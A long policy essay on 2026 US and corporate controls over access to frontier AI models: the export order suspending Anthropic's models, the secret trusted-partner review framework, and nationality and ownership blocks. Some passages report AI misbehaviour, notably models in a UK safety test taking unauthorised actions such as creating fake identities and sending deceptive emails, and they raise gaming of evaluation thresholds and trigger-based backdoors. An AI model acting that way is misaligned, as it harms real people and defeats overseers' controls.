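Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for an explanation on 18 June. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), contains 12 questions, including whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem, whether Commerce had tested rival models against the same standard, and who would decide when access could resume. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires before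 the department controls an emerging technology. They requested answers by 26 June, the day access to Mythos 5 began to return.

Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a licence. Licences suit a manufacturer with a few dozen foreign buyers, but they are of little use to a company with hundreds of millions of users whose nationalities it doesn't know. Anthropic negotiated instead. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the sale. That gave Anthropic good reason to accept terms it might have defeated in court.

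On 23 June, Legion LegalTech asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the statute. Spencer Fane, whose lawyers represented the company, reports in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that Legion dropped the suit once access returned. No judge therefore ruled on whether access to a hosted model is an export, and Commerce can use the same theory again.

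### Objections from defenders and civil-liberties groups

On 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, published an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the order. More than 100 people eventually signed, according to SC Media, and the early signatories included security leaders at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. They argued that the weakness Amazon had reported exists in other leading models and that the ban hurt defenders more than attackers, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Defenders generally obey such orders, while attackers can use stolen accounts or foreign models. The argument is persuasive for a narrow jailbreak but would be much weaker for a universal one, which would give attackers something they could not easily get elsewhere.

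EFF, an American digital civil-liberties group, objected that the government had singled out one company without clear and fair standards. Anthropic was already fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the new order. This is reason to suspect that Lutnick meant to punish the company, but it isn't proof. Amazon's report was real, and on 26 June OpenAI also limited the launch of a new model at the government's request, though the government issued no export order in that case.

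EFF also compared the order with the export controls on encryption software that it fought in the 1990s, when courts accepted that computer code is a form of speech. The comparison is imperfect because those cases were about people who wanted to publish code, and Anthropic keeps Fable's code and weights private. A free-speech challenge would probably have to rest on the answers users receive, and that would be a new question for the courts. Legion's suit might have tested a related question, because it argued that the law protects Fable's output as informational material.

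### The case for acting first

The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless gives the best defence of the government in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Loveless argues that when officials believe a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical questions later. This approach suits hosted models because a developer can switch one back on within hours, but nobody can undo an attack. Secrecy also helps, because a public warning that Fable 5 had an unrepaired weakness would have invited people to look for it, and a long notice period would have given them time to use it.

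This defence supports a short suspension better than one of 18 days. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, because a criminal may exploit a flaw that a defender would have used the suspended model to find and fix. And the need to hide a jailbreak from the public does not justify withholding a written explanation from Anthropic, which already knew about the jailbreak and was the only company able to fix it.

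Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes a procedure that would still let the government act quickly. A new federal agency would have 72 hours to check a claim of acute danger and could then order a temporary remedy. It would have to publish unclassified findings and, within 30 days, issue a written decision. If it missed that deadline, the order would lapse. A narrow jailbreak would call for a repair and monitoring, and only an acute threat to national security would justify an emergency order.

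The 30-day deadline alone would not have helped anyone, because the June controls ended well within 30 days. The 72-hour check would have mattered more. If it had started on the evening of 12 June, it would have ended on 15 June, and an evaluator with access to other models could probably have run Anthropic's comparison by then. Anthropic might still have lost a weekend's business, but its customers would have had an independent answer more than two weeks before Fable 5 came back.

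The weak point is CAISI, the evaluator Rasser wants to build the agency around. It had roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total funding since 2024. The commerce secretary, who signed the June order, can also dismiss its leaders at will. Rasser proposes fixed terms for them and protected funding, which would require an act of Congress. Anthropic has also asked for legislation. On the night of the shutdown, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent statutory process.

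## The White House's list of trusted partners

Ten days before the Commerce Department's order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, President Trump signed an executive order that ruled out licensing AI models and offered developers a voluntary arrangement instead. Officials would examine the strongest models and then help choose the "trusted partners", the organisations that may use a model before its general release. By autumn, the government was clearing partners under rules it refused to publish.

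### From a classified test to a list of partners

The White House's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process that begins with a test of a model's cyber abilities. Security agencies had 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for the test and set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Because the test covers only cyber abilities, a model that was very good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not qualify.

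The director of the NSA then decides whether a model is above the threshold, after consulting the national cyber director and other officials. Developers can ask about a model they are still building, but the law firm Ropes & Gray points out that they may not know in advance whether it will be above the threshold. The firm also points out that the public cannot comment on the criteria, though it usually can for a federal standard.

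If the model qualifies, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. A May draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation.

Finally, the developer and the government select the trusted partners together. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

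Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may then have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so an organisation left off the list would have to rely on another law to challenge its exclusion.

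### What "voluntary" means when export controls are available

The promise not to license models applies only to the part of the order that contains it. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, so the Commerce Department could use export controls against Anthropic on 12 June without contradicting the order's wording. Just Security explains that Trump could not have created a licensing system by executive order alone and would have needed an existing statute or a new one. He therefore probably gave up no power by making the promise.

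The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the June shutdown implicitly threatened every developer, so the arrangement is voluntary in name only. The think tank is left-leaning, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute has also described a "de facto licensing regime". The White House rejects this description. When Trump signed the order, it wrote, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models", according to PBS.

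Developers also have commercial reasons to cooperate. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note that the order has no penalties for staying out, but that companies that do could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts. Outsiders can't tell whether a developer took part to win a contract, which is an ordinary business decision, or because it saw what happened to Anthropic, which would leave it much less choice.

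A useful test would be a case in which a leading developer refused a review and released its model without trouble. This would be hard to spot because neither the government nor the companies have to reveal whether a review took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### GPT-5.6 and the question of who chooses

OpenAI went through a version of this process before the rules existed. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. In a statement quoted by The National, the company said the government had requested the limited release and that it had told officials about the partners' participation. It called the preview a short-term step. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had planned an open launch and called the change "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, and GPT-5.6 came out the next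 day.

The preview lasted 13 days. If a future model spent the full 30 days with the government and then 13 with partners, everyone else would wait 43 days. That wait is reasonable if defenders use it to repair dangerous flaws, but it also gives the partners a head start over their competitors, including those who would have used the model just as responsibly.

OpenAI's statement left it unclear whether officials had chosen the partners or only learned who they were. In July CNBC, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the administration was dictating which organisations could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the White House replied that participation was voluntary (Constantin 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*).

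According to Quartz (2026), CNBC's source expected the decisions to come from Gold Eagle, a programme the White House had launched that month. Under the executive order, Gold Eagle is a clearinghouse that coordinates finding and fixing software flaws. The order covers partner selection in a different section and gives the clearinghouse no part in it. If the report is right, Gold Eagle's role had grown within days of its launch.

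Better evidence emerged in October from a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. The government had to list the records it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises that list. The withheld records include 28 emails and letters to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that identify partners "cleared for pre-release access". The government said the names come from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office.

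Developers probably propose customers, and officials approve some or all of them. This would fit the order's description of a joint selection, and it supports the main point of CNBC's report, that developers no longer decide alone. The White House's reply doesn't contradict this, because it concerns whether developers take part. Even if the programme is voluntary for OpenAI, officials could still exclude a bank that OpenAI would have served.

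### How a company gets on the list

In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", but companies were confused about how to join. If selection does start from customer lists, a company probably has the best chance if it is already a customer of OpenAI or Anthropic and asks to be put forward.

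That would favour large firms with direct contracts. Suppose a rural water utility gets its software and security from a local contractor. The executive order directs agencies to help such utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. But the utility would not appear on any AI developer's customer list, and its contractor might not either. Someone in government would have to add the utility to the list of trusted partners, and there is no public procedure for requesting this.

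An applicant that Anthropic rejects for its Cyber Verification Program can at least read the requirements. An organisation missing from the government's list may not know whether it was eligible, whether the developer proposed it, or whether officials rejected it.

Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which began the records lawsuit, describes other affected groups. Independent and open-source programmers have no apparent way to become partners. A partner's competitors don't know what the partner has learned from the model, and a firm's clients cannot find out whether the firm has early access.

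Secrecy would also make favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee a new model before an election while refusing it to the Democrats, though it offers no evidence that anything like this has happened. Even officials who chose partners honestly would struggle to prove it, because outsiders could not compare the applicants or the reasons for accepting or refusing them.

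### Seven unpublished pages

The order told agencies to design a "voluntary framework" setting out how reviews and partner selection would work. The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July, a day before the deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had jointly submitted edits to a draft, according to the blog Data Privacy and Security Insider.

On 4 August, officials went through the text with selected companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) names Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms among those present. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that only companies taking part in the process would get the details.

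According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relies on sources who described some of the framework's contents, it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". Officials from several agencies carry out the review. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment that keeps detailed logs of who uses it and limits employees' access.

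In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) takes this to mean the developer's own employees. If so, a review could hurt a company that relies on its newest model for research, because its staff would lose much of their access for up to a month. The limit could also improve safety, since companies often use unreleased models internally without outside scrutiny, as OpenAI did in the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

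The framework leaves out open-weight models, including the strongest Chinese ones, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. This spares their developers the review, but Nolan reports a worry that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says a voluntary review was never the right tool for the Chinese models. A trusted partner's head start over attackers therefore lasts only until an open-weight model can do the same work.

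On 9 September, 28 organisations sent Trump a letter asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) organised the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the signatories range from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. The signatories accepted that parts might have to stay secret but asked for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argued that Congress needs the text to write good legislation, and that sharing it only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

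The letter did not succeed. The text was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). On 30 October, the government told Protect Democracy that it would withhold all 30 records it had found (60 pages) and that no part of them could be released separately. No court ruling on that refusal had appeared as of early November.

The government withheld the framework partly under an exemption for classified national security information. That is hard to reconcile with what a White House official told reporters in August, that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Officials may have classified the document afterwards, or it may refer to the classified test. A reference to the test would justify blacking out some passages, but it is a weaker reason to withhold all seven pages.

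### Secret thresholds and secret eligibility rules

There is a good case for keeping the test itself secret. Published test questions could reveal which methods of attack the NSA considers most dangerous. A developer could also train a model to score just below the threshold and avoid a review. Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI start-up, similarly warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that developers might try to "game" benchmarks to escape regulation.

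The case for publishing the partners' names is weaker. Spies and criminals could use a full list to decide whose accounts to steal to reach an unreleased model, and developers have legitimate reasons to keep their customer lists private. But Anthropic named 11 members of Project Glasswing when it launched the programme, so naming partners is not always too dangerous. The government could publish the number of partners in each industry and country without naming anyone.

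Eligibility rules might require a partner to run critical infrastructure, keep logs and check its employees' backgrounds. Knowing these rules would help an honest applicant prepare and would be of little use to an attacker. An impostor could use them to forge better evidence, but Anthropic accepts that risk by publishing its requirements even for its top tier.

Protect Democracy made much the same distinction in its lawsuit. It asked for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' identities, the selection criteria and the legal authority for the programme, but not for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. In response to the request about legal authority, the government withheld a draft executive order, citing lawyer-client confidentiality among other grounds. That may protect the advice officials received, but it doesn't stop them from stating which law they rely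 on.

Unwritten or unpublished criteria also depend heavily on the people who apply them. In November, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, replaced Sean Cairncross as national cyber director. His office had handled the partner lists. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* cites a person familiar with the change who said Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job. Davies may well run the programme better, but applicants may learn of any change in who qualifies only by seeing who gets in.

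The public now also sees less of the government's test results, because the Commerce Department's testing centre (formerly CAISI, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence) has stopped publishing its research. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Some observers think this could bring the centre more money and influence, while critics fear that political staff could soften its findings, a disagreement that published results would help to resolve.

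The administration has been more open about a separate agreement. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page accord on internal controls, audits and outside evaluations (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). In December the White House announced deadlines for carrying it out, including an end-of-year deadline for each company to have an outside auditor, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord covers how companies check their own models, so it does not help an organisation that wants early access to one.

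### Where allied governments stand in the queue

The sources who described the framework to Axios could not say whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner. Practice in 2026 suggests that allies get access after American institutions, which were the first to regain Mythos 5 in June. Kerry (2026) warned in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* that the June shutdown undercut the administration's campaign to export American AI.

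In September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The institute examines frontier models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. A senior US official, quoted by Mint, explained that the developers are American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". If so, the US was applying a general rule to allied governments without having published it.

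The British institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the request seems to have set an order of testing in that case. Anthropic did not provide Mythos 5.1 to the institute, saying that the model was available only to a set of US organisations. In that case, the request seems to have led to the institute's exclusion, at least for a time.

The administration has a reasonable argument for going first. Its own systems run on software that these models can attack, and every additional copy or account creates another chance of a leak. British testing has also had accidents. In July the institute gave Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and turned off key cyber safeguards for an evaluation. Nolan reports that the models then took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code,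 and sending deceptive emails.

Those tests also show what the United States could lose by keeping the institute waiting. The institute found dangerous behaviour and disclosed it, while its American counterpart had stopped publishing. The American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. If both tested at the same time, under agreed security rules, they would probably find more than the American centre would alone. If the institute must wait until the American review ends, it may have only a few days to test the model before release, leaving the developer little time to fix any problems.

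The delay matters to British defenders as well as to testers. A flaw in a widely used operating system is as dangerous in Britain as in the United States. If US agencies and their partners learn of it first, they can repair their own systems at once, while everyone else depends on how quickly they share what they know.

### Review powers in statute

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for giving the government more formal power. In a June essay quoted by Rozenshtein, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a frontier model if outside assessment finds unacceptable risks. Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing for frontier developers and let the government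 stop dangerous training.

Axios reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI and crypto czar, called the November plan "regulatory capture", a term for companies bending regulation to serve their own interests. The suspicion is understandable, since Anthropic can afford assessments that might be too expensive for a smaller rival.

But the present arrangement is at least as open to capture. Three of the largest developers edited the framework together, and smaller companies had little or no say. A bill would go through Congress in public, where competitors could read it and object before it took effect. A statute could also specify what evidence the government needs and let a developer challenge a decision in court, which Anthropic had good reason to want after June.

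A power to block dangerous models would not decide who gets early access to the others, so partner selection needs its own rules on eligibility, reasons for refusal and appeals. The Center for American Progress wants any new power to restrict models to come with mandatory disclosure and court review. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, would move oversight from the national security agencies to a civilian agency, where outsiders could question its decisions more easily. This would help applicants only if the civilian agency also handled the partner list.

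Congress may read the framework before it passes any such law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and have promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House. Starting in January, their committee chairs can issue subpoenas. Agencies cannot use the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions to withhold records from Congress, although Trump could claim executive privilege, a president's asserted right to keep some internal advice confidential.

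## Blocks based on country and ownership

While Washington was deciding which organisations could use a new model early, people in some countries could not officially use even the public models. Anthropic and OpenAI serve only the places on their lists. Anthropic also refuses any company controlled by owners in an unlisted place, wherever the company operates. These rules use origin to judge risk, as do those of several governments that have kept the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, off their employees' computers.

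### Anthropic's 50% rule

Anthropic's terms already barred use in unsupported regions, but Chinese companies still got access through subsidiaries in other countries. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to companies whose ownership subjects them to control from such a region, including any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there.

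Suppose a Shanghai company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in the Netherlands. The Shanghai company's indirect stake in the Dutch firm is 60% of 60%, or 36%, which is below half. But the Dutch firm would probably still lose access to Claude, because the Shanghai company controls the holding company, which controls the Dutch firm. A firm with a 49% Chinese shareholder could keep access, provided that shareholder had no other means of control, such as a right to appoint most of the directors.

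Anthropic's revised usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026, and its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the changes as clarifications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), the ban now expressly covers organisations owned or controlled by people, as well as companies, in an unsupported region. 72news.ru's *Создатель нейросети Claude запретил доступ компаниям из России* (2026) reports that the ban applies to Claude bought through cloud platforms and resellers, and to all of a barred organisation's staff wherever they are. An employee of a Russian bank therefore remains barred while working from Dubai.

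The two reports differ on whose ownership counts. EconoTimes refers to people in unsupported regions, and 72news.ru to citizens of those countries. The difference would matter to a Russian who emigrated to Portugal and founded a company there. The position seems clearer for employees. The Geek's *Anthropic не вводила новый запрет на Claude для россиян* (2026) concludes that a Russian citizen living in a supported country and working for an independent local company is not barred on the basis of citizenship. The US export order of June 2026, by contrast, applied to people because they were foreign nationals.

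Anthropic gave several reasons for the 2025 rule. Companies under Chinese control can face legal demands to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and a subsidiary could use Claude to build products that end up serving the military. A company could also train its own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation, to compete with American and allied firms. That last reason is partly commercial, since Anthropic is one of those firms. But the rule also reduced Anthropic's sales, and an executive put the effect on revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

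### OpenAI's list and the Singapore subsidiaries

OpenAI's restrictions depend more on where customers are than on who owns them. Neither OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* nor Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* lists China, Hong Kong, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Cuba or Venezuela. As of mid-2026, OpenAI served 13 countries that Anthropic did not, including Afghanistan, Ethiopia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Myanmar and Sudan.

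In July 2026 OpenAI and Google confirmed that they were supplying AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having ties to the Chinese military, but the sales were legal, according to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*, which draws on the Financial Times. OpenAI said it does not think "nationality alone should decide access" and that it sells to some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce safeguards and watch for misuse. A month earlier it had suspended API access for users linked to Alibaba on suspicion of distillation.

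Microsoft also supplies OpenAI's models to ByteDance, Ant Group, Tencent and Meituan through its cloud service, according to Digital Today. A Chinese company that Anthropic turns away could therefore buy a competing American model, which weakens the security benefit of a ban by one developer. This access may be changing. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes a new Commerce Department rule in November as part of a wider clampdown on the methods Chinese developers use to build their models.

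### What an address, a bank card or a passport proves

The companies want to know where a user lives and, in Anthropic's case, who controls the user's employer. Both are hard to observe remotely, so the companies look for indirect evidence.

A network address shows roughly where a connection reaches the internet. A virtual private network (VPN) routes the connection through another place, which made many users in Hong Kong appear to be in Singapore. Address checks also block people who should have access. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that customers may have trouble logging in while travelling and may keep getting the error after they return home. It suggests clearing the browser's stored data or trying a different browser.

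OpenAI has also required developers to verify a phone number before getting their first API key, and it seems to reject internet-based numbers. A phone number shows which country it was issued in, so an emigrant who keeps an old number can look like a resident of the country they left. Bank cards create the same problem, because OpenAI blocks customers who use a payment method from a country it doesn't support. This could block someone who has moved from Minsk to Warsaw but still has a Belarusian card. Conversely, some Hong Kong residents registered for Claude with foreign payment details.

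Corporate records can reveal a customer's majority owner only if the account belongs to a company. Ant gave employees accounts linked to its Singapore entity, while ByteDance reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. Ownership records could have exposed Ant's arrangement but not ByteDance's, because ByteDance's engineers were officially private customers.

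Anthropic therefore looks at other signals, including the time zone on a user's computer. The time zone alone is weak evidence of location, because China keeps the same time as Singapore, Taiwan and Western Australia, and a traveller's laptop may still be set to their home time zone. The Russian entrepreneur Roman Dushkin told Kommersant, in *Claude выпутывается из VPN*, that the criteria also include rapid jumps between distant network addresses and Russian comments in source code. If Dushkin is right about the comments, a Russian-speaking programmer in Riga could look suspicious for writing comments in their first language.

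A passport is much harder to fake than a time zone, but it proves citizenship, and Anthropic's rules for individuals concern location. One Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa sent a passport scan to Anthropic's contractor Persona and lost the account immediately afterwards. The Insider's *Пользователи чат-бота Claude сообщили о блокировках своих аккаунтов после верификации* mentions similar complaints from Russians in Armenia and elsewhere. Other users passed verification with Russian driving licences, according to UA.News' *Claude began requiring passports from users in Russia and blocking their accounts*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) found that some holders of Chinese passports reported losing their accounts, while others reported keeping them.

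These stories come from users and do not establish that Anthropic bans people for their nationality. The users may instead have been banned for where they opened their accounts, since Anthropic lists "account creation from an unsupported location" as a ground for a ban. Someone who opened an account in Moscow and later moved to Auckland might be in breach despite living in a supported country. The user in New Zealand received no explanation, which makes it hard to write a useful appeal.

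### Suspensions in Hong Kong and Russia

According to Inc. Russia (2026), a wave of suspensions that began on 1 October 2026 reached Russians who paid $200 a month and had worked from the same foreign network address for more than a year. The notices cited suspicious signals and offered an appeal. Most residents of Hong Kong or Russia who lost access had no right to it under Anthropic's terms, no matter how long the company had accepted their payments. The wrongly suspended users are people like the emigrants described above, if their accounts met the rules.

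Nobody outside Anthropic can say how common such cases are. When CNews published *Россиянам приготовиться. Claude массово блокирует пользователей за использование VPN* (2026), the company had not disclosed how many accounts it had closed in Hong Kong. Inc. Russia puts the number of Russian users affected by an earlier wave, in May, at several hundred. Anthropic's half-yearly ban totals do not show how many bans concerned location or how many of those the company reversed. Kommersant reports that appeals rarely succeed, but its report relies on users' posts and outside experts.

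There are better figures on alleged distillation from blocked countries. In September 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories of copying Claude this way. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and more than 23 million to Moonshot AI, which it said had used 5,400 fake accounts between May and July. Beijing called the accusations unfounded. The Moonshot figures average about 4,300 exchanges per account, or roughly 46 a day if every account was active for all three months. A busy programmer could easily send that many, so Anthropic would need to look for patterns across accounts as well as heavy use by single ones. The figures cover only alleged copying, not ordinary use by students, translators or programmers in China.

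Those people bear much of the harm. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeal*, a banned user with a personal account can still log in to export data. This limits the damage, but the user still loses the tool, possibly in the middle of a project. Researchers in an unsupported region cannot properly include Claude in a comparison of models. They also cannot use it for science, as happened to the bird-flu researcher whose accounts Anthropic banned.

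The location rule also affects companies with no Chinese or Russian owner. Lam's *你付了月費，Claude仍可以一夜收回門匙* cites Reuters reporting that Goldman Sachs removed Claude for its bankers in Hong Kong and that JPMorgan took a similar step in June. Lam points out that if headquarters designs a process around Claude, the Hong Kong office has to choose another model, test the process again and retrain its staff. Anthropic excludes JPMorgan's Hong Kong office from its ordinary models even though the bank, as one of Project Glasswing's first members, was given access to its most restricted one.

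### DeepSeek's app, its servers and its downloadable models

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou. The DeepSeek app became the most downloaded in the United States in late January 2025, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). People can use the app or connect another program to DeepSeek's servers. Because the company publishes its models' weights, they can also run a model on their own computer, which does not have to send anything to China.

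On 30 January 2025, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy, after the company had denied that European law applied to it. The order protected the whole public, but it did not affect people who ran the downloaded model offline, because DeepSeek would receive no data from them.

Most later restrictions concern public employees. By October 2026, Belgium, Italy and Taiwan had prohibited officials from using DeepSeek, while Canada, the Czech Republic, India and the Netherlands had limited its use, according to Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies* (2026). ITPro's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* also lists restrictions in Australia and South Korea and on state systems in Texas, New York and Virginia. Civil servants in these places can generally still use the app on their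 own phones, so the bans protect government data better than employees' personal data.

The US federal government went furthest. In July 2026 the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to the notice quoted in TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*. Khaleej Times' *US bans use of China's DeepSeek by government agencies* (2026) explains that his department has no such power over the military or the intelligence services, but both already had their own restrictions. Private citizens may still download and run the models.

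The DHS gave four main reasons for concern, and they do not apply equally to every way of using DeepSeek.

| | DeepSeek's app | Another program connected to DeepSeek's servers | Downloaded model on an isolated local server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts reach servers in China | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek collects account details and may track devices | Yes | Some account details | No |
| Known flaws in the iPhone app | Yes, on iPhones | No | No |
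| Malware or other flaws in the model itself | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Covered by the US order | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The case against the app is strong. It sends whatever an employee types to a country whose intelligence services have wide legal access to company servers, and outside researchers have found critical vulnerabilities in the iPhone version. The case against a local copy depends only on the last concern, that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The DHS supported this concern by citing the research on the iPhone app, but the weights can be run without the app.

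A local copy of a model can still be dangerous. A developer could train the model to write insecure code whenever a prompt contains certain words, and a tester who never tries those words would miss it. Cutting the server off from the internet keeps an agency's data in but does not stop a programmer from copying insecure code into another system. This risk would justify testing the model first and keeping it away from sensitive code, but it is a weak reason to stop a statistics office from using an isolated copy to sort public documents.

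### Contractors, scientists and a 60-day deadline

The restriction on other companies' products could be the most expensive part of the order. According to ITPro, it covers any technology built with the help of DeepSeek's models and applies to agencies' contractors and subcontractors. Suppose a small firm sells payroll software to a federal agency, and one of its programmers used DeepSeek to write a few functions last year. On that broad reading, the agency would have to remove the software, even though it does not contain a model or contact China. The firm might not know that DeepSeek was used, since programmers rarely record which tool suggested a line of code. Gabrielle Hempel, a strategist at the security company Exabeam, told ITPro that such requirements need to be clear and technically enforceable.

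Agencies that request an exception must name the product, give substantial operational or national security grounds and propose safeguards, according to TechRadar's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*. A government scientist would presumably need an exception to examine DeepSeek's weights for hidden flaws, although that work would supply the evidence the order lacks.

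BOL News' *Trump Bans DeepSeek AI for US Federal Agencies* dates the order to 24 July and puts the deadline for requests 60 days later. The DHS published the order on 19 October, almost four weeks after that deadline, so most suppliers could not read the rule in time. Cybernews dates the order to 26 July, which would move the deadline by only two days. Agencies knew in time, but a supplier depended on its customer to notice the problem and make the request.

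### Origin in place of evidence

There is a serious argument for judging a company by its owners. A firm that has behaved well for years may still hand over data if its government orders it to, so its past conduct is weak evidence of what it would do under pressure. Anthropic has no intelligence service to investigate each customer, but it can often look up who owns a company. A fixed ownership threshold also leaves less room for favouritism than case-by-case judgement.

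Anthropic justified the ownership rule by the pressure that authoritarian governments can put on companies, but its country list does not follow that reasoning, which weakens the argument. It serves Vietnam, Laos and Turkmenistan, whose governments are authoritarian. It does not serve Ethiopia, so the rule as written would exclude a Kenyan subsidiary of an Ethiopian coffee exporter, although nothing in Anthropic's explanation suggests that such a firm is dangerous. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* describes the rule as covering countries that the United States classifies as adversaries. That explains the best-known exclusions better than authoritarian rule does, but it does not explain Ethiopia's either. Anthropic attributes its regional limits to "legal, regulatory, and security risks" in general. If it published a short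 reason for each excluded country, people could check whether it treats similar countries alike.

Distillation is a more specific danger, and the evidence for it concerns AI laboratories. That evidence justifies close scrutiny of Alibaba's or Moonshot's subsidiaries far better than it justifies excluding a Chinese-owned furniture shop in Milan. OpenAI sells to some Chinese-owned firms and suspends those it suspects of copying, which is fairer to the shop, but copying can continue until OpenAI notices. Anthropic's ban did not prevent copying either. The company told Congress that it believed Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges. An ownership rule is easiest to enforce against companies that are honest about who owns them, and those companies are probably the least likely to run thousands of fake accounts.

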